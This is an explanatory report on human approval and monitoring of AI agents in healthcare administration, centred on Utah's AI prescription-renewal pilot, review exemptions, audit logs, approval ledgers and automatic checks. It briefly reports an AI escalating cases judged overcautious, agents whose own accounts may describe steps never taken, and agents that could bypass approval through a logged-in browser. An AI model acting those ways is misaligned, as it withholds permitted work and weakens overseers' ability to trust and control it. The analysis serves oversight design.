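In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. They cover phase one, in which a physician reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewers judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious.

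| Outcome | Cases out of every 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and the physician wanted more information | 6 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this overcautious | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If it included 150 recommended renewals, for example, the 91% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

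These physicians questioned roughly one in eleven renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything unread. The company has an interest in a high agreement rate, which makes its own doctors' objections more convincing than their approvals.

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%, so the second physicians accepted about two thirds of the questioned renewals. This second review could only raise the rate, because it excluded the renewals that the first physician had accepted.

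The choice between Doctronic's two agreement figures, 91% and 97%, could decide whether case-by-case approval ends. Utah's newer pilots, in which AI can start certain treatments, must reach at least 95% agreement before they leave full review. Doctronic would meet that standard only with the higher figure. Its own agreement lists how often the AI matches physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark.

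The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard where good doctors differ, but it does not reveal mistakes that the AI and the reviewers share. Some shared mistakes are likely in the pilot because reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered.

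The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes what a dispensing record can leave out. The record shows which medicines a patient collected, but a full medical record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the medicine. If the patient doesn't mention any of this, the AI may recommend the renewal and the physician may agree, and the pilot will then count the case as a success.

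Doctronic has also said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the proposal attached to the agreement, that figure is for treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of those visits. Neither figure measures prescription renewals, for which the pilot's 91% is much better evidence.

### What 250 cases without a serious error would prove

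If 250 renewals produced no serious error, the true rate of serious errors would be below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If it handled 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors.

The limit also depends on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only two thirds, the limit rises to 1.8%. Finishing phase two as well would lower it to 0.24%, or 48 errors in 20,000 renewals, if all 1,250 cases were clean. It would take about 30,000 clean cases to show that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 contains a serious error.

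Requiring 250 prescriptions per group makes the overall figure more precise. If all 2,250 prescriptions across nine groups were free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.13% overall, but still 1.2% for blood thinners alone. A mistake with a blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding, so the same number of cases gives much weaker reassurance for blood thinners than for vitamin D.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A physician approved every renewal during those months, so the record reflects the AI and the physicians working together, but the pilot is designed to remove the physicians' approval. A better guide to the AI's safety without that approval is what would have happened if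 nobody had stopped the questioned renewals. Doctronic rated the cases in which its system and a physician disagreed, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

In phase three, if an update introduced a fault, as in the earlier example, about 22 faulty renewals would go out on average before a 5% sample caught one, compared with 11 for a 10% sample. If the fault affected one renewal in 200 and the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would take more than four months on average to find it, by which time a patient could have finished a 90-day supply.

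### The argument over suspending it

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot.

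The reply defends the pilot by pointing to the approval step, but the later phases remove that step, so the reply answers the board's objection only for phase one.

The Office's memorandum offers a better argument for the state's position by comparing the AI with how renewals already work. Covering doctors often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Many patients also wait weeks for an appointment, and people who run out of medicine can come to harm, so a prompt but imperfect renewal could be safer than a careful one that comes weeks later.

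The Office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot is meant for long-term illness, where an up-to-date record helps most. The Office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, without requiring either for renewal. One of its reasons was that physicians were already reviewing every case in phase one. That reason won't apply after phase one, and even during it, a physician without the full record can't tell what is missing.

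For the riskier medicines, the Office proposed a process closer to targeted review. Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, has since come off the list of permitted medicines.

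Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises the objection that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem. An approval step can therefore be useful even if the doctor never catches an error in the renewal, and agreement rates don't measure this benefit. Doctronic's agreement partly addresses the objection by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician.

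The same commentary, from March, found no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has since begun one. The American College of Physicians (2026) wants independently validated evidence of safety before the system issues any renewals without a physician's approval. It says researchers should look for important problems the system misses as well as for agreement.

The pilot has moved more slowly than the figure of 250 might suggest. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every refill order in July and that the company expected to switch to automated refills soon. The agreement's first term ran until October, and the Office says any continuation requires a new decision. Meanwhile, the state has widened its programme. That month it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without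 human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### Medicare's home-health agencies and hospitals

Medicare has more experience of relaxing review, but for organisations rather than software. Its Review Choice Demonstration covers home-health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. The programme began in Illinois in June 2019 and later expanded to Ohio, Texas, North Carolina, Florida and Oklahoma.

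An agency first chooses how Medicare will review its claims. It can submit the records for every case before the final claim, have Medicare review every claim after payment, or skip both and accept a 25% cut in what Medicare pays. Agencies that submit records before the final claim can still start care before they hear back, so patients don't have to wait for the decision as they do with prior authorisation.

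Every six months, Medicare calculates the share of the agency's requests or claims that passed review. An agency that reaches 90%, with at least 10 submissions, can move to spot checks of 5% of its claims, have Medicare review a random sample after payment, or keep full review. Some reliable agencies have good reason to keep full review, because Medicare is unlikely to demand repayment later for a case that passed beforehand.

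The demonstration's effect on improper payments is hard to establish. Medicare classed about 59% of home-health payments as improper in its 2015 audit, about 18% in 2018 and about 9% in 2020, but nearly all of this fall came before the demonstration. The 2020 audit covered claims up to the middle of 2019, when the demonstration was only just starting in its first state. Part of the fall probably came from a rule change in 2015, when Medicare stopped requiring doctors to write a narrative explaining why each patient needed care at home. Many claims had failed because this narrative was missing or inadequate.

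Even a later fall would be weak evidence of the effect of spot checks, since agencies qualify for them by being reliable. To measure the effect, Medicare could keep a random half of the qualifying agencies under full review for another six months and then audit both halves the same way.

Hospitals have a similar arrangement. Since 2020, Medicare has required prior authorisation for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, which some patients have for cosmetic reasons. A hospital can become exempt if it submits at least 10 initial requests and has 90% of them approved. Medicare then checks a sample of 10 of the hospital's claims after payment.

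Reviewing ten claims will find few of an exempt hospital's errors. If the hospital submits 1,000 claims and 50 are wrong, a sample of ten will contain 0.5 errors on average. The review works mainly as a deterrent, because a hospital that does badly has to go back to requesting approval in advance. Medicare's annual audit doesn't report exempt hospitals separately, so it can't be used to tell whether they become less careful once they no longer need approval.

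### Gold cards for doctors

Several states require private insurers to offer doctors a comparable exemption, known as a gold card. Texas passed the best-known of these laws in 2021. The law exempted a doctor from prior authorisation for a service if the insurer had approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for that service over six months. State rules set a minimum of five requests.

The state's insurance department found that only about 3% of doctors and other providers had earned an exemption. One obstacle was that many doctors rarely ask the same insurer for the same service five times in six months. A 2025 law lengthened the period to a year, which should help, but the exemption still does not cover self-funded employer plans.

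With so few requests, luck plays a large part in who qualifies. If a doctor has made only five, all five must be approved, because four out of five is 80%, which is below the threshold. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 95% of the time has a 77% chance of qualifying, and one whose requests deserve it 85% of the time still has a 44% chance.

Luck also affects who keeps the exemption. To withdraw a gold card, a Texas insurer must examine a random sample of five to 20 claims and find that fewer than 90% met its criteria. The table shows how often a doctor or hospital would pass if reviewers made no mistakes.

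| True share of claims that fail the criteria | Medicare, 10 claims | Texas, 5 claims | Texas, 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
| 10% | 74% | 59% | 68% |
| 20% | 38% | 33% | 21% |

A hospital with twice the permitted error rate would keep its Medicare exemption more than a third of the time. If an insurer sampled only five claims, nearly a quarter of doctors with a 5% error rate would lose their gold card. Some doctors qualify by luck, so their results will tend to look worse at the next check even if they work exactly as before. An insurer could easily mistake this decline for proof that doctors become careless once they are exempt.

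An AI agent may handle thousands of similar cases in a month, so an insurer or hospital would have less excuse for judging it on such small samples. A sample of several hundred would be comparatively easy to collect. An agent's record can also go out of date overnight if its developer changes the underlying model, whereas a surgeon's habits usually change slowly. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns that vendors may make significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A gold card for an agent should therefore apply to only one version of it.

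### Two comparisons from clinical care

The next two cases are not administrative, but both replaced advance approval in settings where researchers or laboratories could measure more of the result.

Many hospitals try to limit unnecessary antibiotics. Under pre-approval, a doctor needs a specialist's permission before prescribing certain drugs. Under later review, the doctor prescribes freely, and a specialist looks at the case after a few days and recommends changes. *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (Tamma et al., 2017) compared the two at the Johns Hopkins Hospital. Medical teams worked under one arrangement and then switched to the other. The study covered more than 5,000 admitted patients.

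Patients who received antibiotics were treated for a median of six days under later review and eight under pre-approval. On the first day, treatment departed from guidelines for more than half of patients under later review and about a third under pre-approval. By the third day, departures were slightly less common under later review.

A likely reason is that the later reviewer knows more. By the third day, laboratory cultures may have identified the infection, and the specialist can recommend a narrower drug or none. The specialist who gave permission on the first day did not have these results and had no built-in reason to return to the case. But any patient given the wrong drug on the first day had already taken it by the time of the review, which could be serious for someone with a severe infection.

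Later review does not always work better than pre-approval. *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta and colleagues, 2014) found that antibiotic use and the length of hospital stays both increased after a hospital replaced pre-approval with later review. The study did not randomly assign patients. The result may also depend on how often doctors follow the reviewer's advice, which they must do under pre-approval, at least on the first day.

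Later review could also help a payer or hospital judge an agent's work by its results. A week after a booking, staff can see whether the patient needed a second appointment, and after a billing decision, they can see whether the payer rejected the claim. If the agent under-triaged a patient, however, they may find that the patient has become seriously ill.

Hospital laboratories went much further in removing approval. A technologist once checked each result before it reached the patient's record. In many laboratories, software now releases any result that passes a set of rules. It holds a result back if the testing machine has raised a warning, if the value is outside set limits, or if it differs sharply from the patient's previous result, which can mean that someone put the wrong name on the tube. *Autoverification in a Core Clinical Chemistry Laboratory at an Academic Medical Center* (Krasowski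 et al., 2014) describes a laboratory that came to release more than 99% of its results this way.

Laboratories can replace case-by-case approval with later review because they detect faulty machines by regularly running control samples with known values, rather than relying on reviewers. A hospital could test an agent in a similar way by giving it a fixed set of invented requests every morning and comparing its answers with the correct ones. This test would be weaker than a laboratory's because agents can be inconsistent from one case to the next. Still, before any patient's request went out, it would reveal a fault that affects every request to one insurer.

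### What brings full approval back

| Arrangement | What triggers a return to full approval |
|---|---|
| Doctronic renewals | Nothing automatic, although the state can end the pilot at any time |
| Utah's newer treatment pilots | A severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach |
| Home-health spot checks | Spot checks that show the agency no longer follows Medicare's rules |
| Medicare hospital exemption | Fewer than 90% of sampled claims pass |
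| Texas gold card | Fewer than 90% of sampled claims meet the insurer's criteria |
| Antibiotic comparison at Johns Hopkins | The study's timetable, whatever the results |
| Automatic laboratory release | A failed control sample or another fault leads staff to suspend it |

Ending the Doctronic pilot would remove the company's permission to renew any prescriptions with AI, so officials may hesitate to do it over a moderate rise in errors. A rule that returned one group of medicines to phase one would be easier to use. The newer pilots come closer to this. According to the Office's FAQ, those companies must report a severe event within 24 hours, and all their cases then go back to physicians.

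However, a trigger that depends on a severe event works only after someone has been harmed and someone else has connected the harm to the AI. Regular sampling can give an earlier warning. Suppose physicians review 100 renewals a month and restore full approval if they find one serious error. If the serious error rate rises to 2%, they have an 87% chance of finding one in the first month, or 74% if they notice only two thirds of errors. The same rule would also cause some false alarms, restoring full approval in about 18% of months at an acceptable error rate of 0.2%.

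Restoring full approval also requires enough reviewers. If an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and each takes a physician 3.5 minutes to review, the company would need about 580 hours of work a month, or between three and four full-time physicians. A company that has let those reviewers go would have to leave patients waiting, rush the reviews or keep the faulty system running while it hired replacements. An agreement that allows a company to end full approval could require it to show that it can still provide reviewers at short notice.

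## Audit logs, automatic checks and approval before irreversible actions

If a hospital keeps only the finished request and the approver's name, a reviewer who finds an error can't tell where it came from or which other patients it affected. To find out, the reviewer needs a log of the inputs the agent received, the version of each rule it applied, every action it took, the evidence shown on the approver's screen, and the approver's decision and when it was made.

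### Tracing one wrong code

In an invented log, a doctor wants a whole-body PET/CT scan for a man with lung cancer. The US billing code for that scan is 78816, but the agent requests 78815, which covers only the area from the base of the skull to the middle of the thigh.

| Time on 9 June | Who or what acted | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Agent, version 4.1 | Opened the doctor's order, which reads "PET/CT whole body, lung cancer" |
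| 09:02:14 | Agent | Looked up the order in the hospital's code table, version 12, and received 78815 |
| 09:02:50 | Agent | Opened the insurer's scan policy, dated 1 February |
| 09:04:05 | Agent | Attached four documents, with a copy of each |
| 09:04:20 | Approval software | Displayed the patient's name, "PET/CT", 78815 and the four document titles |
| 09:41:02 | Approver, J. Ortiz | Opened the request |
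| 09:41:40 | Approver, J. Ortiz | Approved it without opening the order or any document |
| 09:41:42 | Agent | Submitted the request with code 78815 |

In mid-July the insurer rejects the hospital's bill because the insurer authorised code 78815 and the hospital charged for 78816. An investigator can work backwards through the log. The code submitted for authorisation is the one Ortiz approved, so it didn't change after the approval. It also matches the result of the lookup, so the agent copied it correctly. But the order is for a whole-body scan, so the fault must be in version 12 of the code table, which the hospital installed on 1 June.

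The log also helps explain why Ortiz missed the error. The approval screen didn't show the order's wording, so Ortiz could have caught the error only by opening the order and knowing what the code meant.

To find the other affected patients, the hospital searches for every whole-body order that the agent coded with version 12. Suppose the search finds 46 orders, and 12 of those patients have not yet been scanned. Staff can correct those 12 requests before the scans. If the log held only the submitted codes, the hospital would have to search for code 78815, which might return 380 requests, most of them correct. Checking them by hand at 3.5 minutes each would take about 22 hours.

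If the lookup had instead returned 78816 and the request had contained 78815, the agent would have miscopied the code. The table's version would not help find similar cases, so the hospital would compare the code from the lookup with the code in the request for every case, which software can do in seconds.

The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work can describe steps it never took. The log should also include copies of the evidence, not just links to the chart, because someone may change the chart after the approval. These copies contain medical details, so the hospital has to protect the log as carefully as the chart.

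### What US privacy rules require of a log

Hospitals and insurers in the United States already have to keep logs under HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy. The HIPAA Security Rule requires them to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information, regularly review records such as audit logs, and give each user a unique name or number (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*).

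These requirements are meant to protect information from improper access, alteration and loss. They do not mention the reasons for a decision, the evidence behind it or the version of a rule. HHS's *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017), guidance from the US health department, describes the main purpose of an audit trail as recording what software and users do on a system.

For the PET/CT request, an access log might show that the agent's account opened the man's record at 09:02 and that Ortiz opened it at 09:41. This would help a hospital catch an employee who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis, but it would not help anyone find the wrong code, because the log records neither the version of the code table nor the contents of the approval screen. A hospital can therefore comply with HIPAA's logging rules and still be unable to reconstruct an agent's decision.

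HIPAA's access rules cover software programs as well as people. If an agent works through a nurse's account, the log attributes the agent's actions to the nurse, and an investigator cannot tell which of them acted. Giving each agent its own account avoids this.

HIPAA's six-year retention period covers written policies and records of any activity that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. The rule does not explicitly cover raw log entries, so a hospital that wants decision logs for later audits should set its own retention period for them.

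Federally certified patient-record software must also be unable to change, overwrite or delete log entries and must be able to detect tampering, according to *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed this requirement for removal. The final rule, released in October 2026, cut 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, says the final rule kept every privacy and security requirement, which would include this one.

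HIPAA is unlikely to require decision logs soon. A proposed update to the Security Rule is off the health department's current agenda until at least July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The Privacy Rule changes the department published in November focus on patients' access to their records and on sharing information between providers, according to Hellman's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026).

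### A log detects nothing until someone reads it

From 9 June, the log contained evidence of the wrong code, but the hospital learned of it five weeks later, from a rejected bill. Logging helps detect errors only if a person or a program examines the log.

Software that compared each order's wording with its code every night could have found the fault on the first day, but someone would have had to think of that comparison beforehand. A person reading a random sample of complete logs can notice problems nobody anticipated, but will take much longer to find a rare one.

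The same log also provides a check on the approvers. It shows that Ortiz spent 38 seconds on the request and opened nothing. This entry alone proves little, since Ortiz may have prepared the patient's file that morning. But if most of an approver's decisions look like this, the approval step is probably catching few of the errors that can be found only by reading the chart. In the Cigna case, outsiders had to rely on internal documents to learn how long doctors spent on each denial, whereas a regulator could request a decision log directly.

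### Storing the approval inside the transaction

A log can show afterwards that an agent acted without approval, but it can't stop the agent. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design in which software checks for a valid approval immediately before any irreversible action outside the organisation. They point out that an entry saying "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice saw, which version she approved or which policy applied. For a prior authorisation request, the design would work like this:

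1. When the case starts, the system fixes the version of the hospital's approval policy that will apply. It also fixes the current state of the ledger, a record to which software can add entries but whose existing entries it can't change.
2. Software examines the planned steps and confirms that every route to submission passes through the required approval.
3. The approver sees a defined set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the request.
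4. The system adds the decision to the ledger with the evidence, the approver's identity and credentials, the policy version, the time and a digital fingerprint of the request. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the request's contents, so changing one digit of the request changes the fingerprint.
5. A separate program, the only one with the password for the insurer's system, compares the ledger entry with the request. It submits the request if they match and blocks it if they don't.

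The last program checks four conditions. The case must have received the right approval for its route. The approver must have decided under the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed at the start. The request must be identical to the approved one. Any earlier approval the system reused, or automatic rule it applied, must also meet set conditions.

This would stop an agent from skipping the approval step or swapping an attachment after approval. It would not have stopped the wrong PET/CT code, because Ortiz approved that exact request under the current policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not establish whether the reviewer decided correctly. The design makes an approval step harder to bypass but does not raise the share of errors that approvers notice.

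### What the Guarded Commits experiments measured

The first experiment tested the software that examines the planned steps. The researchers generated 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or an approval that covered only some routes. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. However, the researchers had designed it to find these faults, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a hospital's messier workflows.

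The other experiments used 271,035 records of past human decisions about code changes, machine translations and writing suggestions. Of these records, 252,386 included the finished item, and the system reproduced the item's fingerprint in every case. An investigator could therefore confirm later which version a person had approved.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also estimated how many reviews the system could skip by reusing earlier decisions on matching cases and by applying automatic rules to code and translations.

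| Material | Records | Reviews skipped | Skipped cases in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | About 38% |

Much of the disagreement over translations came from one rule, which skipped human review of short, low-risk passages that passed checks on vocabulary and structure. The human reviewer had decided differently in about 63% of the extra cases the rule let through. The researchers could identify the rule because the ledger recorded what had authorised each case. In the disagreements they could classify, reviewers had mostly smoothed awkward phrasing or moved phrases around, and the rule's checks did not cover either.

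Even when the system only reused decisions about identical passages, about a third of the skipped translations differed from what the person had done. This may be because two translators can reasonably edit the same sentence in different ways, so a difference does not necessarily mean that one version was better.

Reusing a decision would be riskier in prior authorisation. Two requests with the same diagnosis, scan and insurer can look identical on the form even though one patient's chart contains a reason to refuse. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that reusing a decision is safe only if the comparison covers everything relevant to that decision. For most requests, that would include the chart, and few charts match exactly.

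None of the experiments used health data or a live system, and none compared the design with an ordinary approval step. The public records contained no proof that the reviewers had the authority to decide, so the researchers tested the authority check with invented credentials.

The hardest part for a hospital may be keeping the password away from the agent. An agent that works through a staff member's logged-in browser can press the submit button regardless of what the ledger contains. To prevent this, the hospital would have to block the agent from the submission page and have a separate program send the request. This is easier if the insurer accepts requests directly from other software.

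### Required fields, code rules and hard stops

Automatic checks can examine every request equally thoroughly, but they find only the kinds of fault that someone has described in advance. A required-field check finds empty fields. An eligibility check queries the insurer's system to see whether the patient has cover on the date of treatment. Code-pair rules flag combinations of codes that should not occur. For example, Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative lists pairs of procedures that a provider should not normally bill together for the same patient on the same day.

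The wrong PET/CT request would pass all of these checks. Its fields are complete, the patient has cover, and both scan codes are plausible for lung cancer. A rule that compared the order's wording with the code would catch the error only if it used a different code table from the agent's version 12.

Code-pair rules can also reject correct work, as Cigna's PxDx did with van Terheyden's vitamin D test. A hospital can have staff review the cases its own rules reject, but this takes more staff time the more false alarms the rules produce.

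When a check fails, the software can show a warning that the user may dismiss, or it can block the action, which is called a hard stop. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop on orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that increases its effect. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the hard stop. The researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients.

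Making people supply information can work better than asking them to confirm it. In a trial by Adelman and colleagues (2013), a pop-up that asked doctors to confirm the patient's identity reduced apparent wrong-patient orders by about 16%. Having doctors re-enter the patient's initials, sex and age reduced these orders by about 40%. An approval screen could similarly ask the approver to type the name of the scan from the order, which would have made Ortiz open the order.

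Both trials concerned doctors' orders, and neither measured the share of an agent's errors that a check catches. There appears to be no published figure for this share for required-field, eligibility or code-pair checks in administrative work. Insurers can count the claims their rules reject, but that count includes some correct claims and omits wrong claims that pass. A hospital could measure the catch rate by planting different kinds of error in copies of old requests and running the copies through the checks. Software can process thousands of copies overnight, so this would be much cheaper than a similar test of human approvers.

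The public workflows that Tang and colleagues examined rarely stop when an error occurs. Only 1,829 of the 6,003 workflows had any built-in error handling, and the researchers could link it to the AI model's output in only 684. Of the 5,383 places where a workflow handled an error, about a third made the software try again and 2% stopped the workflow. Most of these mechanisms respond to technical failures, so they would not react to a wrong code in the correct format.

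### Confidence thresholds

In many designs, the agent gives each case a confidence score and escalates those below a threshold. A hospital can choose the threshold by running the agent on past cases with known answers and plotting the error rate against the share of cases the agent keeps. Ye and colleagues call this plot a risk-coverage curve.

Suppose the agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 requests. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, it might keep 8,000 requests containing 40 errors and escalate 2,000 containing 160. Raising the threshold to 0.97 might leave it with 5,000 requests containing 10 errors. Staff would then review 3,000 more requests containing 30 errors, or one error per 100 requests, compared with about one per 13 at the lower threshold. The gain shrinks as the threshold rises because the remaining errors are in the requests to which the agent assigned the highest confidence.

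The curve is only as reliable as the agent's confidence scores. A well-calibrated agent is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.90. Ye and colleagues warn that a common measure of calibration can rank models wrongly because it depends on how researchers group the scores. They also warn that risk-coverage results are hard to compare across tasks. A threshold that works for scans may therefore be wrong for appeals, and a new model version needs a new curve.

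Confidence scores are least useful when nothing in the agent's information looks wrong. In the PET/CT case, the order was clear and the lookup returned a single code, so the score would probably have been high. A confidence threshold works better for blurred faxes, conflicting notes and criteria that the chart only partly meets. Even in those cases, agents may escalate too often. In the Utah prescription pilot, physicians judged 31% of escalations overcautious.

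### Delayed sending and undo periods

A hospital can also hold a finished action for a set time, during which anyone can cancel it. Adelman and colleagues' trial offers some indirect evidence for this, because it suggests that people notice some of their own mistakes within minutes. The researchers looked for likely wrong-patient orders, which they defined as orders that a doctor withdrew within ten minutes and then placed for someone else. When they phoned the doctors soon afterwards, about three quarters of these orders proved to be real mix-ups.

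That evidence applies less well to an agent, because there may be nobody thinking about the case after the agent finishes. The delay helps only if it gives a person or a program a chance to get new information. For example, a patient might reply to a text message to say that the appointment is for the wrong clinic, or software might find that two agents have requested the same scan.

Holding a day's requests together can also reveal faults that no single request would show. If a hospital normally sends eight requests a week for whole-body PET/CT scans and suddenly sends none, a program that counts codes could raise an alarm. An approver who saw only one of the requests would have no reason to suspect an error in the table. At that volume, though, days without such a request would be common, so the program would need several days of data, and the first few wrong requests would still go out.

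The right delay depends on the action. A clinic can hold a routine booking for an hour with little downside, provided it reserves the slot. Holding an urgent authorisation overnight could harm the patient, and holding a triage decision defeats its purpose.

Some actions can be partly reversed even after they take effect outside the hospital. Staff can usually withdraw an authorisation request or cancel a booking, but they cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's records to the wrong insurer. An agent therefore needs a check before it sends records, even if it can book appointments without one.

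### A second model as reviewer

A second AI model can review every case, including free text, which fixed rules handle badly. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, by Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), includes a small test of this kind of review. The researchers asked models to match words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" with groups of patients, and scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reviewed and corrected the answers of a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.

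The review lowered the average bias score by 0.474 and reduced bias in 75% of the categories, but it left substantial bias in some. Simply telling DeepSeek-V3 to be fair lowered its score by only 0.237, which could have been due to chance.

GPT-4o was itself biased in the main test, with an average score of 0.45, and it linked Black patients with non-compliance almost every time. A model can apparently correct a fault in another model's work even if it commits the same fault, at least when its instructions name the fault. Similarly, the nurses caught far more wrong-patient errors when their checklist included a step to verify identity.

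Word-matching is very different from administrative work, but this bias could affect prior authorisation. Before approving a scan, an insurer may ask whether the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy. If the notes are ambiguous, an agent that associates the patient's race with non-compliance might conclude that the patient did not complete it. A reviewing model with the same association could accept that conclusion.

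All ten models that Jia and colleagues tested showed such biases. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can acquire the same associations and misconceptions. This helps explain why their errors overlap as much as Kohli found. A reviewing model that reads the agent's explanation might also accept a plausible justification for a biased choice. One reasoning model in Jia's study was less biased than its standard counterpart, but it often gave plausible medical justifications for the biased choices it did make.

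According to Ye and colleagues, models that judge text also tend to rate an answer higher if it is longer, appears in a particular position or was written by the same model. The researchers recommend changing the order of the answers, adjusting for length and having people regularly check a sample of the judgements. The bias towards length is a problem for authorisation letters, where a long, fluent argument can hide a missing billing code.

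The information a reviewing model receives may matter more than which company made the model. A second model that saw only Ortiz's approval screen would have had little chance of catching the wrong code. Even a weaker model could have caught it if given the original order, an independent list of codes, and the question "Does this code match the scan in the order?"

### One approval in place of several

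When an agent prepares an authorisation request, a hospital could have staff approve it once, before submission, instead of also approving each earlier step. Identifying the patient, picking the code and attaching the documents change nothing outside the hospital, so staff can still correct them at the end. Software could check eligibility, required fields and codes along the way.

On the detection curve that Lijo uses, four short approvals find as many errors as one long review if the total time is the same. A reviewer finds 20% of errors in 1.1 minutes. Four reviewers who each spend that long would find 59% of the errors already present at the first look, if their misses were independent, and so would one reviewer who spends about 4.5 minutes. In practice, four approvals would probably do worse, because each approver has to open the case again and may rely on the earlier approvals. The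 request also has to go through four queues instead of one.

The calculation assumes that all approvers know the same things. If the single approval goes to a billing clerk, the hospital loses the ordering doctor's knowledge of the case. The hospital can keep some of that knowledge by sending the doctor one specific question about the scan and leaving the rest of the form to the clerk.

A single approval at the end also comes too late for some errors. An identity check at the start is still worth keeping, because a request built on the wrong patient's chart can look consistent to the approver. Staff also need a list of unfinished cases, with a deadline for each, because a stalled agent produces no approval request.

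The final approval also can't undo anything the agent has already done outside the hospital. While preparing the PET/CT request, the agent might phone the man to ask for his consent, or send his records to another clinic to obtain an earlier report. The hospital therefore has to identify every step where the agent can contact someone or send something, and require an approval or an automatic check before any that can't be reversed.
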